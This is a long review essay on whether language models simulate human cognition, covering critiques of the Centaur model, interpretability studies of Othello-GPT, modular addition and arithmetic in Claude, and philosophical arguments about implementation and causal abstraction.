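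Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own choices in three tasks. In the slot-machine task, one machine paid out 80% of the time for fifty rounds and then only 20%. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama was worse at predicting choices but switched more convincingly. The comparison in this task was with a simple learning model, not with people. In a card-sorting test not included in its further training, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of correct ones.

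In the third task, which Binz and colleagues had also used for such runs, people choose between two slot machines. They have either one or six free choices, and they explore more when they have six. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned an average of 54.1, close to people's 52.8, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't respond to the number of choices the way people do, and that its choices, unlike people's, didn't improve over the six rounds.

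The two groups measured different features of the behaviour, so they disagree partly about which features a simulation must reproduce. In Simmons's terms, Centaur could simulate the participants for an observer who checks only their earnings, but fail to do so for one who checks the effect the task was designed to measure. The second observer's test matters more here, because a psychologist who ran this experiment on Centaur would want to see that effect.

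### Changing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to understand a task to predict what people do in it. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and either removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time.

When the instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the choices left, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate responses. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it also made some use of the text around the choices.

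The order to answer "J" is the least convincing part of the test. Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the altered text still contained a record of someone who often pressed another key. A good predictor should expect that person to keep ignoring the order. The result with only the choices is more convincing, since it shows that a model can beat the specialised models on some tasks without any information about what the task is. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute notes that four tasks aren't enough to refute the wider programme, but thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof.

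### Changing the question

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, ran something close to an intervention on the referent. They changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 short descriptions of good and bad behaviour from earlier studies, so that each meant something very different. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four language models ten times each.

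One original scenario described someone who "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". In the altered version, the purpose was to shave him. People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. People also approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, but GPT-4o-mini rated both at about 3.8.

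| Who gave the ratings | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |

Centaur's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original descriptions, but 0.61 on the altered ones. The original result would have satisfied many observers, but the models' ratings didn't change with the situation the way people's did.

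The evidence against Centaur is weaker than the evidence against the two GPT models. Schröder and colleagues also compared how closely each group's ratings of the altered descriptions followed its ratings of the originals. The difference between people and Centaur was not significant after correction for multiple tests, although they did find a significant difference when they fitted separate lines to the two sets of ratings.

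Schröder and colleagues explain the results too simply when they argue that language models generalise to similar strings of tokens, not to similar meanings. Centaur's ratings moved more than half as far as people's when almost all the words stayed the same, and the models that translated Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's nonsense passages had very few familiar words to use. The four models tested are also well behind current ones, so the experiment can't show how today's models would rate the same descriptions. It does show that close agreement on familiar questions doesn't reliably predict agreement on altered ones.

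### Simulating behaviour or simulating minds

Namazova and colleagues say that a simulated participant doesn't need to work as a person does. They compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. This is simulation in Simmons's sense, and they object that Centaur isn't yet good enough at it. Schröder and colleagues' experiment also concerns models' answers, although their title uses the word "psychology". Their main advice is not to use those answers in place of people's.

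Binz and colleagues also use "simulate" for behaviour, but they present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. They report that its activations predicted people's brain activity better after the further training. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the result is a path towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur comes with no proposed mechanism and the same method could fit data unrelated to minds. Other critics told O'Grady (2025), who reported on Centaur for *Science*, that it can recall far too many digits for a model of human memory.

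Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* and support it with an experiment. They gave five general language models information about the rewards in one of Centaur's tasks, with no further training on psychology data. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). When they withheld the rewards for the current round, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, about as badly as guessing. The comparison with Centaur is rough because they had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

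They conclude that matching people's choices doesn't show that a system makes choices as people do. That is right, but their experiment didn't examine how the models reached their answers, so it doesn't show that any of them lacks a human-like process either. They also rate Centaur on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.96 for matching human behaviour in this task and 0.17 for sharing the mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people. The second score is low partly because Centaur's weights don't change during the task, which they take to mean that it doesn't learn from rewards as people do. But a network with fixed weights could keep a running estimate of each option's value in its activations. That would count as functional simulation under the working definition if the estimate changed with each reward and drove the next choice. Only a study of the activations could show whether this happens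 in Centaur.

A simulator with unknown workings can still help psychologists explain people's behaviour. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used the language model Centaur to search for theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings each. They started with two simple theories: that people go by the most reliable rating on which the products differ, and that people count how many ratings favour each product. A program built on another language model designed experiments to tell the theories apart, collected Centaur's answers and rewrote whichever theory did worse.

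After 25 rounds, Jagadish and colleagues tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories' average squared errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the starting theories. The starting theories were easy to beat because both ignore the size of the differences between ratings. More impressively, the better new theory came close to 0.018, the error of theories that the same program had developed from those ten experiments.

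Jagadish and colleagues argue that Centaur had to reproduce only the regularities in human behaviour that separate one theory from another, and didn't have to match people exactly. They ran the search once, on a task similar to some in Centaur's training. Each choice was independent of the ones before it, so the problems Namazova and colleagues found in long runs couldn't arise. The theories, not Centaur, explained people's choices by stating how someone weighs the ratings, so nobody had to know how Centaur made its own choices.

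## What processes have been found inside language models?

To find out whether a network itself carries out a process, researchers have to study its activations, and they need a standard for deciding what an activation stands for.

### When does an activation represent something?

Millière and Buckner draw two conditions from philosophical theories of representation. To represent something, an activation must carry information about it, and the network must use that information. Probes test for the first condition and interventions test for the second, as in the experiment where erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at verb agreement.

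A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose a frog's brain sometimes responds to a bee in the same way as to a fly. If the response represented everything that triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never mistake one for the other. Many philosophers therefore say that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and that it gets this function from a process of selection. That process is evolution for a frog and training for a language model. Evolution kept the frog's response because it helps frogs catch flies, so a frog that responds to a bee has made a mistake.

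Once researchers have an account of what an activation is supposed to represent, they can look for cases where it misrepresents the input. If a model writes "are" after a singular subject, they can use a probe to check whether the subject's number is decoded from the activations as plural. If it is, they can push the activations towards "singular" and run the model again. If the model now writes "is", the original error probably came from misrepresenting the subject. If the probe had already decoded "singular", the error more likely came from elsewhere.

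Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet these conditions and two more: that representations mirror the structure of what they represent, and that the system reasons with them in familiar ways. Millière and Buckner are more cautious about representations of the world outside language. A model trained to predict text needs to keep track of subjects and verbs, but it is less obvious that this training gives any activation the function of tracking facts. They discuss the suggestion that later training could give activations this function by rewarding accurate answers.

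Functional simulation requires a network's activations to represent a process accurately and change in step with it. The best-known evidence that activations can do this comes from research on a board game.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. In 2023 Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no information about the board or the rules. It learned to output legal moves nearly every time, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

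In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) retell Li's story about a crow that sits outside a window and hears two people call out their moves in a board game. The crow begins to call out legal moves too. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

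Researchers found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Li's probes could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But linear probes, which multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up, could not identify black and white discs. Neel Nanda and others then labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes read nearly every square correctly. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's predicted moves fitted the edited board. The network was therefore using the information, although finding it in a simple form depended on choosing the right labels. This leaves open how much such a mapping depends on the researchers who choose it.

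Millière and Buckner define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of a domain and that the system relies on to succeed. Othello-GPT seems to have a world model in this sense. They also consider two stricter definitions, one requiring the world model to respect the domain's rules consistently and the other requiring the system to use it for planning, for example by trying out several future moves internally. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT plans this way.

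In a 2024 analysis, the pseudonymous researcher jylin04 and others concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right. A network could use similar rules to track a token that moves left (L) or right (R) around a ring of five squares. One rule might be that five Rs in a row leave the token where it was, and another that an L next to an R has no effect. A third might rule out certain final squares for strings that begin in a certain way and end in RR. With enough overlapping rules, the network would nearly always have the right position in its activations, but nobody would find a single procedure that updates it.

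This exposes a gap in the working definition of functional simulation. The definition requires internal states that track the process and drive the output, but it doesn't require a single rule that takes the network from one state to the next. By that definition, Othello-GPT simulates the game whenever the rules it has learned produce the right board. Someone who thinks simulating a game means applying the game's own rules could accept all the experiments and still disagree.

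### Addition on a circle

Other small networks have learned a much more unified method. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The ring example is modular addition on five squares, where 3 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap round at 113. It first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. Much later in training, it suddenly got almost all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

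The network had learned to use trigonometry. We can see how this works on the ring by placing the five squares at equal distances round a circle, so that each step forward turns the token through 72 degrees. Square 3 is then at 216 degrees and square 4 at 288. If a and b are the angles of the two numbers, the network can get the position of their sum from two identities taught in school:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

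sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The angles 216 and 288 add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144, the angle of square 2. The network doesn't need to subtract the full turn because angles repeat every 360 degrees. It scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum. Square 2 scores 1, its neighbours score about 0.31 and the other two squares score about −0.81.

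With 113 numbers, the points are so close together that the neighbours of the right answer score more than 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation with several step sizes, each a different multiple of the basic angle. A wrong answer that scores well with one step size will usually score badly with another, and only the right answer gets the highest score with all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz note that a network's internal complexity often falls just as it begins to generalise, which suggests that a compact rule is replacing a large store of examples. But the change is more gradual than the jump in accuracy suggests. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that the trigonometric method developed while the network was still using memorised answers, so for part of its training the network was both recalling sums and calculating them. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, as training removed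 the memorised answers.

This is strong evidence that training on examples can produce a real algorithm. People wouldn't have guessed this algorithm from the right answers alone, since the network neither counts round the ring nor carries digits. Ziqian Zhong and others later showed, in *The clock and the pizza*, that small changes in the set-up can lead networks to learn other methods for the same task, and sometimes several methods that run in parallel. These networks trained on a single small task, though, while a chatbot has to learn arithmetic along with everything else.

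### Addition in a chatbot

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Given 36 + 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they can. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The path for last digits can be a table with a hundred entries, one for each pair of digits. The estimate can be quite inaccurate, as long as it isn't so far off that another number ending in 5 looks more likely.

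When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method gives the right answer, but it is not the process the researchers found. Asking a model what it did is therefore a poor substitute for examining its activations.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding, in the sense that it could get the right sum for two numbers it might never have seen together. It was also relying on a lookup table and an estimate, which many people would call pattern matching. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Nikankin and others had described arithmetic in language models as a bag of heuristics in 2024. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model, so the example can't show how current models do arithmetic, but it does show that heuristics can combine to produce exact answers.

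### Following a series of changes

Li and colleagues' study of reshuffled objects is the closest real counterpart to the ring example. They worked out in advance what different methods would look like inside a network that had to follow three or five objects through a hundred reshufflings. A network that updated the arrangement one reshuffling at a time could handle about one more in each layer, while one that merged neighbouring blocks, as the block adder does, would double the number handled in each layer.

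The researchers found the doubling pattern both with probes and with interventions, in which they replaced the activations for the beginning of a sequence with activations from another sequence. Once a block-merging network has passed information from the early tokens to later ones, it no longer needs the early activations. The stretch of activations that the network no longer needed grew longer with each layer, as expected if the network merges blocks.

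Some models combined merging with a shortcut. Any reshuffling amounts to a series of swaps between two objects, and the number of swaps needed to reach a given arrangement is always odd or always even. A network can rule out half the possible arrangements by counting swaps, without working out the arrangement itself. A ring of six squares would allow a similar shortcut. Every instruction moves the token between an even-numbered square and an odd-numbered one, so after an even number of instructions from square 0 it must be on 0, 2 or 4. The models that used the shortcut learned it before they learned to find the exact arrangement.

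Models that differed only in the order of their training examples could learn different methods. Both kinds were perfectly accurate on sequences up to about the length they had trained on, and much less accurate on longer ones. The models that used only merging were generally more accurate on longer sequences than those with the shortcut. The models with the shortcut often still got the odd-or-even part right when they got the exact arrangement wrong, and Li and colleagues suspect that these models relied partly on memorisation for the rest.

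These networks carried out something like the block adder's method, but only within a limited range, whereas the block adder works on strings of any length. Li and colleagues also point out that the patterns they found are necessary but not sufficient signs of a method. Their results rule out step-by-step updating in the models they tested more firmly than they establish every detail of what those models did instead.

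### Mechanisms that work for any content

An induction head is a mechanism that repeats sequences from earlier in a text. If "Michael Jordan" appears and "Michael" comes up again, the model should often predict "Jordan". According to Beckmann and Queloz, one attention head first tags each token with information about the token before it. When the model reaches the second "Michael", a head in a later layer finds a token that came after "Michael" and copies it. The same two steps work for "Harry Potter" or any other pair.

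Copying whatever came next the last time a word appeared is about as plain a case of pattern matching as one can imagine. By Shea's criterion it is also general rather than content-specific, because the procedure is the same whatever the words are. A critic and a defender of language models could therefore both use it as their best example.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a more abstract version. A model that reads "cat dog cat" and "red blue red" should continue "sun moon" with "sun". If the examples had been "cat dog dog" and "red blue blue", it should answer "moon". Attention heads in the early layers convert the words into variables that depend only on which words match. Heads in the middle layers use the pattern in these variables, rather than in the words, to predict the next variable, and later heads convert that variable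 back into a word.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026) reported the same signs in three heads of a separately trained model. At the last token of each example, these heads attended to the earlier token that matched it. Their output was similar for all examples of one rule, whatever the tokens were, and transplanting it had the expected effect on the model's answers. This is good evidence that the heads ignore content, though the rules concern only whether the third token repeats the first or the second.

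In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for structure in a much wider range of tasks. They started from the problem of representing order with lists of numbers. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the lists for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. One solution is to combine each item, or "filler", with its position, or "role", before adding. For a pair of letters, we could let A be 1, B be 2 and C be 3, and use (1, 0) for the first position and (0, 1) for the second. Then CA is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC is (1, 3).

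The general formula is W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ is the list of numbers for a filler and rᵢ is the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and Σ adds up the results for all the filler-role pairs. W then stretches and rotates the sum, and b shifts it, so the final numbers may encode the structure even when they look meaningless.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's results, and ran the rest of the network. They tested this first on a network that reverses lists of letters, then on other small networks, and then on seven language models. The networks' behaviour changed little or not at all. They examined one model, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also edit the representations. When they moved "clever" from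 the subject's role to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

A network could in theory store a separate representation for every word in every position, but it would need an enormous number of them. The formula also worked for new combinations of words and positions. When McCoy and colleagues fitted it without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject, it still gave the right results for such sentences. This suggests that the models combine words and positions systematically.

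It is much weaker evidence about the process that follows. The formula describes how a model represents "4 − 7", with 4 in one role and 7 in another, but doesn't explain how the model gets −3. In the ring example, we could describe RRL perfectly as R in the first position, R in the second and L in the third. Both the step tracker and the lookup table need that information, so the description doesn't show which one the model uses.

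### Good predictions from an incoherent picture

Othello-GPT and the networks that add on a circle had learned much of the structure behind their training data, but a network can predict very well without doing so. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and others studied a transformer trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It almost always gave legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its directions included streets that couldn't exist. The model also handled detours badly.

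Vafa and colleagues turned this into a more general test in 2025. They argue that how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task should reveal what it has learned about the domain. One of their domains closely resembles the ring, except that the token moves along a line of up to five squares with a wall at each end, and can also stay where it is.

Vafa and colleagues give each square a random label, 0 or 1. They train the model briefly on a few strings, each with the label of its final square, and have it label others. They repeat this with many random sets of labels. If the model relies on the token's position, it should give two strings the same label whenever they end on the same square. Across these repeats, it should also not keep giving the same label to strings that end on different squares. Both results are scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

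| Network, on a line of five squares | Treats strings with the same final square alike | Tells different final squares apart |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Transformer trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM without earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| LSTM trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, as the step tracker does. The LSTM did better than the transformer, which has no such state built in. Training on Othello games did not help the transformer, which scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures with that training and 0.71 and 0.84 without it.

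All the trained networks had passed an easier test on the line, in which the move they gave the highest probability was always legal. A network that always predicted staying put would also pass, because that move is legal on every square. The test is harder in Othello, where no move is always legal, and the networks still predicted a legal move about 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues think the networks learn just enough to predict which moves are legal. They trained a network to draw the Othello board, and the boards it got wrong often had the same legal moves as the real ones. This was a different network from Othello-GPT, so the result doesn't contradict the probes that read Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly, but it does show why we should test more than legal moves.

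A network might also fail this test even though its activations contain the full board, because a little extra training may not be enough for it to learn to use that information in a new task. The test measures how readily the network can use the information for other purposes. The score is still useful because networks that scored better also did better at learning practical new tasks, such as identifying which colour had more discs.

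In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The transformer's predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to describe them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass.

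The network clearly hadn't learned Newton's account of orbits. But the test may be unfair in one respect. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a network could predict orbits very well with almost no information about that mass, which it needs to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an ideal learner that recovered the law, but that learner had the true masses. The strange formulas are also weak evidence that the network follows a different law in each sample, because a program that fits formulas to inaccurate predictions can easily find a different one every time.

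Vafa and colleagues compare the network's success to that of Kepler, who described the planets' paths as ellipses and predicted them accurately without a law of gravity. The network may simulate a planet's motion along its path well, but the experiment gives us no reason to think it simulates a force acting on a mass, so whether it counts as a simulation depends on which process we care about. A chatbot differs from this network because its training text includes Newton's law, while this network was trained only on coordinates.

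### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz try to bring such findings together by distinguishing three kinds of understanding in language models, each of which builds on the one before:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a pattern of activation that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers strengthened it, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge, and named it as the food with the most calories at McDonald's.
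- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects such concepts into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can keep track of facts that change. Othello-GPT's board is their main example.
- *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them, as when a network stops memorising sums and starts to calculate them.

The scheme is useful because it separates achievements that people often confuse. The bridge pattern meets the conditions of information and use, but recognising a bridge isn't a process with stages, whereas tracking a board is. A rule like the trigonometric one explains how a network can get from one stage to the next. Whether any of the three amounts to understanding is more contentious. Searle would say that none does, since he could follow any of these procedures in his room. Beckmann and Queloz claim only that the structures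 function similarly to human understanding.

They also hold that this work differs radically from human understanding, because a language model has many mechanisms running in parallel. Claude's two paths for addition are one example. Millière and Buckner describe another, involving syllogisms such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Language models can form a general circuit for these arguments that ignores what A, B and C are. But when the logically correct conclusion conflicts with facts the model has learned, other parts of the network can override the circuit. A model might therefore follow a logical rule for one argument and rely on learned facts for another of the same form.

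A system might treat all contents alike in its behaviour even though the mechanisms behind that behaviour are sensitive to particular contents. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a comparison of people and language models, credit this possibility to Enyan and McCoy's *A unifying perspective on language model representations* (2026). The original step tracker is an example, since its ten narrow rules together handle every possible string.

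One proof in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* similarly constructs a transformer that tracks a complicated system in stages, using a finite lookup table to convert the results so far into the input for the next stage. So if researchers find a lookup table or a narrow rule inside a model, they still have to find out what the rest of the network does with its output. According to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares the symbolic structure in large models to a pointillist painting, which looks like separate dots up close and forms a pattern only from further away.

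### Two classes or a continuum?

If networks fell neatly into two classes, we would expect to find tables of answers in some and step-by-step procedures in others. The ring example shows why many systems could fall in between. Imagine a series of devices that cut a string into blocks, look up how far each block moves the token, and add the results. For a string of ten instructions, they differ only in how much they store and how much they calculate:

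| Instructions in a block | Stored entries | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 |

The device in the first row can follow the token one square at a time, and the one in the last row only looks up the answer. No row in between marks the point where looking up ends and calculating begins. The difference is sharper only with longer strings, where a device that can't add results can't give an answer.

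Real networks also differ in more than one way, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from worst to best. Othello-GPT keeps track of an entire board, but updates it with many local rules. The networks for modular addition use an elegant general method, but only for one small task. Li and colleagues' models merge blocks by a general method that fails on sequences much longer than those in training, and some also use a shortcut.

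A large language model can contain all of these processes at once. Whether it calculates or recalls may depend on the problem and even on the wording. For example, familiar facts can override a model's circuit for syllogisms. Researchers can sometimes determine which process a particular model uses for a particular task, but the finding may not hold for other tasks.

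## When does a mapping from a network to a process show that the process is running?

To say that a network tracks a board or a token, researchers need a mapping from its activations to squares. They choose this mapping themselves, and if any mapping is allowed, they can find the same process almost anywhere.

### A rock that follows the token

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them). *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

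Putnam's main premise is that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation from its surroundings keeps reaching it. If so, we can map the rock's states to the token's positions on the ring. The string RRRLRRRR takes the token through squares 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 0 and 1. We watch the rock for nine minutes and call its states in those minutes s₁ to s₉. Then we define "on square 2" as being in s₃ or s₅, "on square 3" as being in s₄ or s₆, and so on. Under these definitions, the rock goes through all the token's positions in the right order. The same method works for any other sequence. The philosopher Shagrir discusses Putnam's claim alongside Searle's similar claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

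Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping describes only one run. The rule "on square 4, R leads to 0" covers every occasion on which the token is on square 4, but if a cloud had passed over the rock in the eighth minute, the rock might have entered a state with no label. Nothing in the rock corresponds to moves that didn't occur in this run, such as L from square 0. Similarly, a videotape of someone's life goes through the right sequence of events, but it could not have responded to different ones. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s₃ or s₅" isn't a natural state, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

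Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. This is a weaker version of Putnam's claim. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Maudlin about consciousness. Disabling a part of a system that was idle at the time would change how the system responds in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it would change the system's experience. Whatever the answer for consciousness, cases that didn't occur matter when we ask whether a language model adds, because we want to know what it would do with other numbers.

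### Why a memory is enough

Chalmers then shows that his own stricter conditions are still too easy to meet. To meet them for an automaton with no input, a system needs only a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it.

Automata that respond to inputs, such as the ring walk, are only slightly harder to implement. Chalmers proves that a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs. The record puts the system in a different state for each history of inputs, so we can label each state with whatever state the automaton would have reached after that history. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and an input record to the first machine, it implements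 the second.

To avoid this result, Chalmers requires the states to have structure. When someone adds on paper, for example, the state consists of a digit in each column and a carry, and each can vary independently. Chalmers calls an automaton with such states a combinatorial state automaton. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of component states. Very few physical systems have the right structure to implement a complicated one.

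This reply works well against rocks but leaves other cases open. In the ring walk, as the step tracker carries it out, only the token's position changes, so the requirement adds nothing, and a record of inputs with a table of answers still implements the walk. Shagrir discusses another difficulty, that under Chalmers's theory a single system can implement several automata at once. Requiring separate regions is also too strict for neural networks, which often spread one quantity over many units and use each unit for several quantities.

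### Swapping one internal state

Causal abstraction is a newer way to state the requirement that a system should mirror a process in unrealised cases too. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, present it as an account of what it takes for any physical system, including a brain, to implement a computation. Its core is the equation

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

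L is the network, H is the proposed process and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the matching intervention on the process, and τ translates the network's states into states of the process. We should get the same result whether we apply i to the network, run it and translate its states with τ, or apply ω(i) to the process and run that.

Researchers usually test this with an interchange intervention, which swaps a state from one run into another. Suppose we think a device follows the token on the ring and want to test its state after the fourth instruction.

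1. We run the device on a base string, RRRLRRRR. The token should be on square 2 after four instructions, and it ends on square 1.
2. We run the device on a source string, LLRLLLLL. The token should be on square 3 after four instructions, and it ends on square 4.
3. We run the base string again, but stop after four instructions and replace the state that supposedly stands for the position with the corresponding state from the source run.
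4. We let the device finish the base string, RRRR. A token on square 3 would end on square 2, so the device should now answer 2.

Neither original run ended on square 2, so the device can't pass by repeating an earlier answer. Researchers try many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the model Llama handles cyclic concepts, defines causal abstraction over a chosen set of input pairs, which makes explicit that a perfect score covers only those pairs.

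The step tracker passes because it stores the position. Two other devices are less clear cases. The tally device counts the Ls and Rs separately, and at the end it subtracts the number of Ls from the number of Rs and takes the remainder after division by five. The storage device records the instructions, and at the end it looks up the whole string in a table.

| Device | State after RRRL | State after LLRL | Answer after the swap |
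|---|---|---|---|
| Step tracker | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Tally device | r = 3, l = 1 | r = 1, l = 3 | 2 |
| Storage device | "RRRL" | "LLRL" | 2 |

Neither tally is the token's position, but (r − l) mod 5 gives the position after every instruction. The swap works only if we replace both tallies. If we replaced only r, the device would have one R and one L after four instructions, and would end with the wrong answer, 4. The map treats some different states as the same, as abstractions normally do. For example, seven Rs and one L give the same position as one R and no Ls. The map also needs only one subtraction and one remainder, however long the string is. The tally device therefore seems to follow the token and write its position in an unusual notation.

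For the storage device, the map has to translate "RRRL" into square 2 and "LLRL" into square 3. It can do this by following the moves in the stored string, which is the input record from Chalmers's proof, but then the map does the computation we were looking for in the device. The device still passes every swap on strings in its table. It would also pass if we proposed that the token moves in the opposite direction and the device mirrors the final square, because we could translate the stored strings into those positions instead.

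We know the right map in these examples, but for a neural network, researchers normally train one. In distributed alignment search, they fix the process in advance, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts an alignment map until swaps in the translated activations have the effects expected from the process. In Simmons's definition, the observer supplies the translation instead. The simplest alignment maps only rotate the space of activations. If we plot the tally device's l and r and turn the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures the difference r − l and the other measures the total, so we can swap the difference without changing the total.

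Geiger and colleagues studied a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. They couldn't find a set of units that represented whether the objects in a particular pair matched, but they did find these variables after rotating the network's activations.

### Any algorithm in any network

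Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
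- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.

Most of these are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second one, if we ignore rounding.

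The proof uses the network much as our map used the storage device. Since different inputs produce different activations, the activations record the input. The map can recover the input from them, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and put it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map converts the new combination of coordinates into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm would give. The map does most of the computation, and the network only needs to keep the record and be able to produce the answer.

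Geiger and colleagues regard this as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because the added causal conditions don't block it. Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it.

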